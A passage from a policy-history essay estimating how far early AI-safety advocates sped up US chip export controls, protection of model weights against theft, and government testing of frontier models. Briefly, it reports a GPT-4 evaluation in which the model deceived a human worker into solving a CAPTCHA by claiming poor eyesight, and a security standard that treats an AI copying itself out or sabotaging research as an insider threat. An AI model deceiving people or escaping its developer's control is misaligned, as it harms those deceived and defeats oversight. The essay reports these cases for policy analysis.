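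By then the controls had many supporters with no connection to CSET. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the export-control bureau of too often putting individual companies' interests before national security. Rules issued in December 2024 banned exports of the fast memory that AI chips need and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a framework for controlling AI chip sales worldwide.

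### After the designers left

The second Trump administration withdrew the worldwide framework in May 2025. It had also banned sales to China of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had adapted to the rules, but in August it reversed that ban in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) reports that in December Trump decided to approve licences for certain more advanced chips. The best known is the H200, a close relative of the H100, which Biden's officials had hurried to keep out of China. A licence doesn't oblige any Chinese company to buy. Chhabra argues that China's leaders want an entirely Chinese supply chain and will take American chips only until they have one.

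The administration was tougher on equipment than on chips. Its AI plan of July 2025 recommended new restrictions on the components of chipmaking machines. In late August the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences before shipping equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. So within a year of the designers' departure, the government had loosened the chip controls but kept and partly extended the equipment controls, which had the longer history before CSET.

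We would expect that difference if the equipment controls had broad support in the government and the country-wide chip ban depended more on a few people, but there are other explanations. The administration dismantled much of the government's expertise on technology in general. It closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped to design the controls, and the export-control bureau lost at least 30 per cent of its policy and licensing staff. One former official compared the result to running a nuclear non-proliferation regime "with no physicists". Officials were also using export controls as leverage to obtain rare earths, minerals that China had stopped exporting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also learned to take his case directly to the president.

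Some people outside the original group also objected to the change. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep". The Trump administration had itself banned the H20 before allowing it, and a Trump official pointed out that Biden had left the chip uncontrolled. Biden's former officials reply that they would have restricted it eventually. Many Republicans evidently still supported chip controls, but this did not stop the president from allowing H20 exports.

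### When would each part have come?

Two events in the following year would have pushed the government to act even if it had issued no rules in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the value of AI chips obvious. In September 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made, a more advanced chip than the American thresholds were supposed to allow. Without the earlier controls, SMIC would probably have made such a chip at least as soon, and Congress would have demanded a response.

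The United States would therefore probably have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment anyway between early 2023 and the end of 2024. The White House already wanted such controls during the transition, both parties supported them, and the first Trump administration had begun the work. The allies would have been the main cause of delay. A less determined group might have waited for the Dutch and the Japanese to agree, while those governments waited for the Americans to show that they were serious. The controls might also have been narrower, with more Chinese factories added to the Entity List instead of limits for the whole country.

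It is much less certain when the chip ban would have come without early advocates. It could have come as early as mid-2023, when AI was widely discussed, or it might still not have come. Commerce favoured a looser limit even in 2023, and Nvidia, which had not expected the 2022 rules, would have been a stronger opponent of a later ban. The company was worth roughly $500 billion when the White House group was at work, according to ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, and ten times as much by late 2025. If Biden had not imposed a country-wide ban by January 2025, it is doubtful that Trump would have imposed and kept one, given what he did with the ban he inherited.

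The speed-up model can turn these judgements into rough numbers. The table covers October 2022 to October 2026, for a scenario in which the group from CSET and the commission had not been in the White House. The probabilities are guesses informed by the evidence above.

| | Chipmaking equipment | Country-wide limits on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| At about the same time | 30% | 10% |
| Later | 60%, by one year on average | 60%, by a year and a half on average |
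| Not by October 2026 | 10% | 30% |
| Expected speed-up | 1 year | 2.1 years |

More than half of the speed-up for chips comes from the 30 per cent chance that there would still be no ban. Lowering that chance to 15 per cent and setting the chance of a ban at about the same time to 25 per cent gives a speed-up of 1.5 years.

A funder, though, wants to know what would have happened if CSET had not existed. Some of the same people would still have gone into government, and McGuire came from a commission that Congress had set up. If there was an even chance that a comparable group would have formed anyway, founding CSET sped up the restrictions by an expected total of about six months for equipment and a year for chips. If CSET had published no papers but its staff had still taken their White House jobs, little would have changed, because the published advice on equipment was already in circulation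 and the government didn't follow the advice on chips.

That is still a large effect for one think tank, though it may be hard to repeat. Buchanan recalls Matheny asking how many similar opportunities existed and whether the group could do the same for ten more. They later did something similar for biology equipment, but Buchanan knows of nothing else on the scale of chips.

### Do the controls make AI safer?

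Advocates deserve credit for speeding up a measure only if it improves safety. People disagree about whether the export controls slow China's AI progress and whether slowing it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. It argues that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Restricted technology seems to be getting past the current controls too. Schneider told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began, and Buchanan replied that a tougher option would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment from the start. Smugglers have also moved AI chips into China,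 sometimes in orders worth more than $100 million.

Supporters of the controls answer that they can slow China down even if some chips get through. An analyst named Sanders, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that the controls greatly hinder Chinese AI development even with smuggling at its current level. Chhabra thinks that critics who point to Chinese progress are making the wrong comparison. China has engineers, electricity and money, he argues, so its progress should be compared with what it would have achieved if it had also had the chips. This is the right comparison, but it makes it hard to refute the claim that the controls work, because however fast China progresses, it might have progressed faster without them.

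The effect also changes with time. In 2022 Sheehan expected the rules to be devastating for one to three years. After four to ten years, he expected China to begin finding alternative suppliers. He thought the outcome beyond that was deeply uncertain, and that Chinese companies might emerge strong and free of American leverage. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

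The value of the controls therefore depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive within a few years of 2022, the controls apply during the period that matters most. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the main lasting effect of the controls may be a Chinese chip industry that nobody outside China can influence. A Brookings article from February 2026 argues that critics of Trump's December 2025 decision assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is close, when progress has in fact levelled off. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the article's view of progress looks weaker now, but the value of the controls still depends on timing.

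Even effective export controls might not make AI safer. The argument that they would is that an American lead gives developers time to test their systems and slow down if they find problems, without fearing that a Chinese rival will overtake them. Buchanan says that the controls give the United States time and that it gets "zero points" if it fails to use it, but he mainly has in mind getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies. Sullivan's stated aim, quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", which doesn't require American companies to use any of that lead to be more cautious.

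The controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. They reflect a view of AI as a contest that one side has to win, and they reduce the trade that Washington could threaten to cut off. Khan and Flynn's original plan would have kept China dependent on foreign chips, and a government could later have used that dependence to demand safety standards as well as to block weapons work. The country-wide ban gave up part of this leverage to limit Chinese computing power immediately. The people from CSET probably did more to bring about the ban than any other part of the rules, so if giving up that leverage was a mistake, their largest contribution did harm.

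## Would AI companies have protected their models from theft anyway?

Export controls on chips make it harder for a Chinese developer to train a powerful model, but they do much less to stop anyone from running a model that an American company has already trained. A thief needs the weights, some chips, and knowledge of the model's design, which the weights may reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a stolen copy could generate about 750 words for less than half a cent and ignore the developer's restrictions on customers and monitoring of their use.

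### Why companies spend too little on security

An AI company has an obvious reason to guard its expensive models, but it bears only part of the harm if a dangerous one spreads. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and cost everybody else $20 billion, and a $300 million security measure would cut the chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. A company that counts only its own losses won't buy the measure, because it would save the company just $100 million in expected losses, even though it would save society as a whole $1.1 billion. These numbers are invented, but the company's savings are much smaller than society's whenever outsiders bear most of the harm.

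The gap between a company's loss from theft and the harm to everyone else is wider in the worst cases, for two reasons. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people a stolen model harms. And a foreign army that runs a stolen model in secret may not take any customers from the company that built it.

In a footnote to their 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser described another harm from poor security that falls mainly on outsiders. They reasoned that an AI project's leaders will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. Poor security can therefore make a developer rush even if no theft occurs.

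Strong protection also slows research, because it limits who can work with the model and how. Some of the experts RAND consulted said that a model's weights can't be secure unless the company limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A company that accepts these limits may fall behind competitors that don't.

### RAND's five levels

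RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, applied everywhere |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
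| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Leak prevention ahead of other company goals, and four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

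RAND also learned from its interviews that many organisations, including some that don't develop frontier models, had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. It expected the top levels to need far more investment than organisations would make by default. Commercial motives could therefore be enough to reach level 2 but far too weak to reach level 5.

### From the 2019 warning to company policy

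Zabel and Muehlhauser were worried about states, so they were asking for security near the top of RAND's scale. A reader who had hired security consultants told them that hiring them was no harder than other hiring. They replied that they wanted people who could plan against new threats, possibly including targeted attacks by states, which is a rarer skill than securing a company's servers.

Another reader reported that their post had led him to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday. Two people thanked in the post for their comments, Jeffrey Ladish and Paul Crowley, later worked at Anthropic. Ladish was on its security team by May 2022, when he wrote a follow-up with Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* again urged people worried about catastrophic risk to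 give security priority. In April 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which is part of the effective altruism movement, added information security to its list of top career paths (*Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, 2023).

Companies made their first detailed public promises on 21 July 2023, when seven of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. Anthropic, another of the seven, said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that it had also advocated for the commitments. That July it published *Frontier Model Security*, which called for "two-party control", meaning that no employee can take a sensitive step alone. Anthropic wanted advanced AI to be treated by the government somewhat like critical infrastructure, and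 thought the government might eventually make security measures compulsory.

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the company's precautions to how dangerous its models had become. For models above a certain level of danger, Anthropic promised strong security against criminals and other non-state attackers, and some defence against states. It based this standard on RAND's then-unpublished report.

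Anthropic adopted the advocates' framework and acknowledged where it came from, which is much better evidence of influence than the order of events alone. But its founders had left OpenAI largely out of concern about safety, so this was partly early advocates persuading one another. RAND's report had similar origins. Matheny, by then RAND's president, co-wrote the interim version, and the final version's acknowledgments include Heim and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

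### Leaks, a breach and a prosecution

While the advocates were writing, companies were also losing valuable things, and the most relevant loss was Meta's. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in March somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as the one clear case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It calls an early 2024 leak from the French company Mistral an arguable second.

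Even after the leak, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023. This didn't break the promise it made to the White House that month, which covered only weights that a company had chosen not to release. Once a company has given its weights away, it has no commercial reason to guard them, regardless of what others might do with them.

The OpenAI breach had even less visible effect. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, so for more than a year outsiders judging the company's security didn't know about the breach. Other companies may have had undisclosed breaches too, so any public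 history of AI theft may be incomplete.

The most thoroughly documented theft happened at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time Ding founded an AI company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which the company wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

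Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought this range didn't fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done.

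Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five organisations. None of this needed early advocates, because the FBI and prosecutors used ordinary laws against theft and espionage, as they would have for stolen engine designs. But the punishment came more than four years after the first uploads and was fairly light, so it may not deter the next employee who gets a similar offer, and protection still depends mostly on what companies do beforehand.

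### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, a method called *distillation*. Hiding the model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the company still has to send answers to its customers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

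Companies have a strong commercial motive to stop this kind of copying, because it can produce a cheaper rival within months. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on how many requests one set of login details can make, and a company would probably want such limits even if it weren't worried about catastrophic risk. But here too its interests differ from society's, because it loses business if a copy competes with its product, while outsiders are more concerned about whether the copy has kept the original's safeguards.

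Apart from the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, all these incidents involved ideas, designs or answers rather than model weights. The advocates had concentrated on weights because a frontier model's weights fill a very large file, which is easier to watch than a design an engineer can carry in her head. RAND has since widened its scope. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five more levels for protecting research knowledge. Some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. If advocates drew companies' attention to weights at the expense of research secrets, their effect on what companies protected was partly unhelpful. But the known cases can't settle this, because a state that had stolen weights successfully would keep quiet about it.

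### Companies with fewer ties to the advocates

Google offers the best evidence of what a company does by itself. Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009, ten years before Zabel and Muehlhauser's post. Google then redesigned its internal network so that being in the building or on the company's network no longer gave anyone automatic access. Security specialists call this *zero trust*, and RAND later included a demanding version of it in level 3. So an attack unrelated to AI led a large company to adopt an important part of what the advocates later asked for.

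But Google's defences were apparently less effective against its own staff, since Ding went on uploading files for about a year. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees as well as outside criminals. Google had not fully reached that standard by 2023, even though it was rich, had one of the world's best security teams, and had strong commercial reasons to protect its chip designs.

OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and more closely tied to the advocates, but they also had a commercial reason to protect their weights, because they sell access to their models. OpenAI told VentureBeat, for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it offered outsiders its best models only through an online service to keep the weights and source code under its control. A leak would let anyone offer the same service more cheaply. Once ChatGPT had shown how much customers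 would pay, investors would probably have insisted on decent security even if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

Meta and Mistral, by contrast, published the weights of many of their models and hoped to benefit from other people's use of them. Neither seems to have adopted anything like Anthropic's 2023 policy on its own initiative. A company's business model therefore predicts fairly well how strongly it protects its weights, at least up to the level that keeps out criminals and competitors.

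No company appears to have publicly aimed to resist a state's top-priority attack before the advocates described that goal. This would be expected if the incentive argument is correct, but it is not proof, because a company preparing for such an attack would have good reasons not to discuss it.

### How much protection exists in 2026?

By May 2025, when Anthropic first applied the stricter standard in its policy to a new model, it had put several of its earlier proposals into practice. The improvements it listed included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, tighter control over the software on employees' computers, and two-party authorisation, which it had called for nearly two years earlier.

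Other companies have disclosed less. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that nobody publicly states which of RAND's levels the developers have reached. The speaker also said that some researchers still kept weights on their own computers, though this was likely to become less common.

The most detailed plan for the top level of security is a preliminary draft from March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes attackers comparable to 1,000 skilled people who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To resist them, a company would have to build facilities to intelligence agencies' standards for secret material, disconnect its research network from the internet, and vet its staff in five grades. Physical limits on the network's connections would stop anyone from quickly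 moving a whole model out, even if every other defence failed.

The draft comes from a nonprofit task force, founded in March 2025, that wants frontier developers to have the option of this protection by 2028 or 2029, meaning they could put it in place within six months of deciding to. So even people who work on the problem full time don't expect a company to be ready before 2028. The task force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The AI chips now on sale also lack some of the security features the draft calls for, and manufacturers need years to add them.

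The task force's advisers show that the idea has spread well beyond the early advocates. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief security officer, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and former security leaders from Google and the National Security Agency (NSA), but note that the advisers don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The group acknowledges taking its goal and terminology from RAND.

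Anthropic has meanwhile promised less. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the change, the company cited RAND's statement that robust protection against states was not currently possible. It also replaced some firm promises with public goals and will grade its own progress towards them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

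Anthropic did keep working on the problem. One of its goals was to start ambitious research projects on information security, and in April 2026 it announced that it had launched the projects it had planned. But it has decided that it can't promise the top level of security while its competitors don't, even though its founders worry about catastrophe and it had asked for strong security since 2023. This is a clear example of the incentive problem. If Anthropic won't make that promise alone, a company that worries only about its own losses is even less likely to.

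### What the government did

A government can narrow the gap by paying for protection, requiring it or helping to provide it. The NSA acted early, announcing an AI Security Center in September 2023 to help American companies and defence contractors protect AI systems from foreign attackers. The agency was already responsible for helping contractors keep out foreign spies, and it would probably have extended that work to AI around the same time without anyone's advice. Companies wanted the expertise too. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, the retired general who had led the NSA when it set up the centre.

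Advice from the NSA helps companies that want better security, but a company can ignore it and spend the money on research instead. The Biden administration went somewhat further in January 2025. Its framework for worldwide chip sales also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, and it mainly governed companies' deliberate transfers rather than theft.

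The rule had little time to work because the Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Chris McGuire, one of the White House officials behind the chip controls, confirmed a year later that the government was still not enforcing the controls on models.

In June 2026 the same administration restricted a model itself, much more abruptly. Schneider (2026) interviewed McGuire a few days later in *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available, on a Tuesday. By Friday the company had taken it offline because the Commerce Department had sent it a private letter restricting foreign access. The apparent cause was a report, passed on to the administration by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that users could get around the model's safeguards.

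McGuire had not seen the letter and was unsure how it worked legally, but he understood that it barred foreigners from using the model anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not easily check every user's nationality, so it had to stop serving Americans as well, and presumably some of its own employees lost access. Biden's officials had generally avoided applying this kind of rule to foreigners within the country because of the burden on business. McGuire agreed that powerful models needed regulation, but called the government's approach "ad hoc" and said it risked scaring off investment.

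The letter was about misuse by customers, not theft, and nothing in McGuire's account suggests that it required better protection for the weights. But it does show that officials who had dropped their predecessors' rule would still control access to a model when its abilities alarmed them. McGuire credited the change in Washington to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, which had powerful hacking abilities. The letter came in June 2026, 17 months after the unenforced rule of January 2025. If that rule had stayed in force, 17 months would be a reasonable first estimate of how much sooner the advocates and their allies brought in government control of access to models. Because nobody enforced it, the actual gain was close to nothing.

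### How much sooner?

AI companies would have adopted the protections in RAND's first two levels anyway, and at about the same time, because these are ordinary good practice and any company whose income depends on its software has reason to follow them.

The advocates probably sped up protection against criminals and disloyal employees, but not by much. A rough guess for the leading companies that sell access to their models is that, without the advocates, this protection had a 50 per cent chance of coming at the same time, a 40 per cent chance of coming a year later and a 10 per cent chance of coming three years later. That gives an expected speed-up of about eight months. The speed-up is probably larger for Anthropic, where advocates shaped the policy from the start, and close to zero for Google's defences against outsiders. This estimate assumes that Anthropic would still have existed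 and that only the earlier warnings and RAND's work would have been missing. The estimate would be higher if Anthropic had not existed either, but a different set of developers would then have been building frontier models, and nobody can say much about their security.

Nobody is yet known to have protection against a determined state, so we can't measure how much sooner the advocates brought it about. They have sped up the planning. Secure buildings and new chip designs take years, so a company that decides in 2028 that it needs this protection could get it a year or two sooner because the task force began in 2025. The plans will protect models only if a company makes that decision or a government requires it.

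### How different?

The advocates affected the kind of security companies adopted more than when they adopted it. Without them, companies would still have hired security staff, and some of those staff would have worried about attacks by states. Google had known since 2009 that Chinese hackers could get into its systems, and thinking about such attackers is the NSA's job. The advocates added a reason to protect a model more heavily than its commercial value justifies. When Anthropic tied its security to the dangers of its models, it accepted that the right amount of protection depends partly on how much a thief could harm other people.

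RAND's levels also gave companies and officials a common way to describe how secure a developer is. A customer or a regulator can now ask whether a company could keep out a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence service, which is more useful than a promise of "industry-leading" protection. A security firm or standards body would probably have produced some scale for AI companies eventually. That scale might well have covered only the attackers that ordinary customers worry about, and left out the top level because no company could reach it.

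The least conventional addition comes from Thiergart and colleagues, who count an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the company, or to sabotage research, as a kind of insider threat. They expect much of the protection against states to work against such a system too, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. An ordinary security team would have had little reason to plan for this threat in 2023. After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, the team would hardly have needed an advocate to suggest it.

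## Would governments have started testing frontier models anyway?

An agency that wants to test an AI model before its release needs staff who understand the technology, a set of tests, and the developer's permission. Britain and the United States began acquiring all three in 2023, with help from early advocates. In 2026 a model with unusual hacking abilities alarmed the White House, and security officials designed their own testing process in two months. They might have done this whenever a model frightened them, or they might have managed it so quickly only because other people had spent three years preparing.

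### Tests for dangerous abilities

Whittlestone and Clark's August 2021 proposal covered many subjects besides danger. The narrower idea that someone outside the company should check a new model for dangerous abilities before release owes a lot to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's 2013 collection of opinions.

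Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could get money, copy itself onto other computers and avoid being shut down. In these preliminary tests, the model could not do so effectively. With some help from the researchers, though, it got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

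Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) made the general case for such tests. It distinguished between what a model can do, such as hack into computers or help build a weapon, and what it tends to do when nobody is steering it. It recommended that developers test for both, let outsiders test too, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. The co-authors, some of whom worked at the companies whose models they wanted tested, included Whittlestone, Clark, Christiano and Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of UK AISI.

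### What governments were already doing

The US government had tested some kinds of AI for decades. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has compared face-recognition programs since 2000. At the start of 2021, Congress passed a law requiring NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023, having started work on it well before ChatGPT was released.

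That framework helps organisations find and reduce problems such as errors, privacy violations and unfair treatment. It doesn't involve government staff testing models, and it didn't require NIST to look for dangerous abilities. But NIST's interest in measurement has continued without much help from the advocates. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST opened a platform for grading AI models in selected areas with exclusive data. Without the advocates, NIST would probably still have measured language models eventually, as it had measured face recognition, but it would have been more likely to test their accuracy than their ability to copy themselves.

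ChatGPT gave governments a reason to act on AI quickly. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months. AI had not been a central subject at the G7 summits of 2021 and 2022, but in 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a detailed code of conduct for AI developers.

The G7 code covers tests for "self-replicating" models, a danger few officials would have thought of by themselves in 2023. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who had worked on the chip controls, has said that the code was "built heavily upon" the promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Those promises also mentioned self-replication, and ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for it a few months earlier. This is good evidence that advocates influenced what the code covered, but the G7 would very likely have written some code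 without them.

### A British taskforce changes its purpose

Early in 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others build products on. The government promised safe AI but put more emphasis on helping Britain build and adopt the technology, so that the country would not depend entirely on foreign companies.

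In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Under Hogarth the taskforce focused on testing frontier models for danger. By September its advisers included Christiano, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. ARC Evals was one of its first partners. In early November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where several leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test models before release. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute.

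Britain had therefore set the money aside before the advocates took charge of it. Under a different leader, the taskforce might have spent much more of the £100 million on computers for British researchers and start-ups, which makes Britain one of the clearest cases in which advocates changed a measure's content. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May to discuss the risks, and he presumably knew Hogarth's views when he appointed him. By June Sunak wanted somebody who took the danger seriously, and he could have found other candidates.

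In September 2023, Politico reported that people linked to effective altruism had gained influence over Sunak's plans. Critics complained that talk of future catastrophes distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and suited the large companies.

### Biden's order and the American institute

The executive order Biden signed on 30 October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to give the government the results of its safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. That week the administration also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would run its own tests. The Commerce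 Department put it inside NIST.

Advocates had documented roles in both. RAND helped the White House with the order, as Matheny had acknowledged, and in April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Shortly before his appointment, VentureBeat cited anonymous sources who said some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it because they feared his association with effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity.

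Those complaints are also evidence of what NIST would have done without the advocates. If its own staff resisted hiring someone who had invented tests for dangerous abilities, NIST would probably not have developed such tests by itself in 2023. But the advocates also needed NIST, because it had a mandate from Congress to work on AI risk and no power to punish companies, which must have made it easier for developers to let it test their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their new models before release.

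Barnett interpreted governments' activity in 2023 as their own response to better AI. The change of US administration in January 2025 was a better test of that claim, because most of the officials who had set up the American institute left and their successors distrusted its purpose.

### Testing under Trump

When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order, which ended the duty to report test results. Three days into his term, he signed another order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026). Kraus explains that some Republicans considered "AI safety" a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris that February.

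The institute survived all this. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security". He also gave it the new task of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. But its main work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It kept testing frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July, Trump's AI plan assigned it to lead assessments related to national security.

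Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both governments dropped or played down the subjects that mattered most to the advocates' critics and kept those closest to the advocates' concerns, which a security official would also have picked.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. He had given up his shares in Anthropic to take the post, but the White House forced him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials there were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and was fighting the Pentagon in court. So at least one part of the administration was still willing to put someone from the advocates' world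 in charge of testing, but another part overruled it.

CAISI expanded the next month anyway. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals. By then, all five developers had accepted voluntary tests, and CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the new deals allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if its safeguards make it refuse to try.

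Government testing in the United States evidently didn't depend on the advocates staying at the top. It is less clear whether it depended on them at the start, because much of the support in 2026 came from companies that had worked with the institute for two years, through relationships formed in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more money and responsibility, and Anthropic renewed its agreement while suing another part of the same government. CAISI also had no permanent basis in law, so it could easily have disappeared if the companies or Lutnick had turned against it.

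### Mythos and the June order

The day before the May agreements, reporters learned that the White House was considering mandatory reviews of AI models before release. It was doing so because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. Some of them publicly compared such reviews to the Food and Drug Administration's process for deciding whether a medicine may be sold.

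Trump nearly signed a weaker, voluntary version in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited technology executives to the ceremony when it cancelled the event. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that might make the United States lose its lead over China.

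On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model and that some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30. If Sacks's remark helped delay the order, the advocates' reputation briefly worked against a measure they would probably have supported. That reputation did not stop officials who wanted the measure for their own reasons.

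White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the full text. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the following process:

- The agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
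- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

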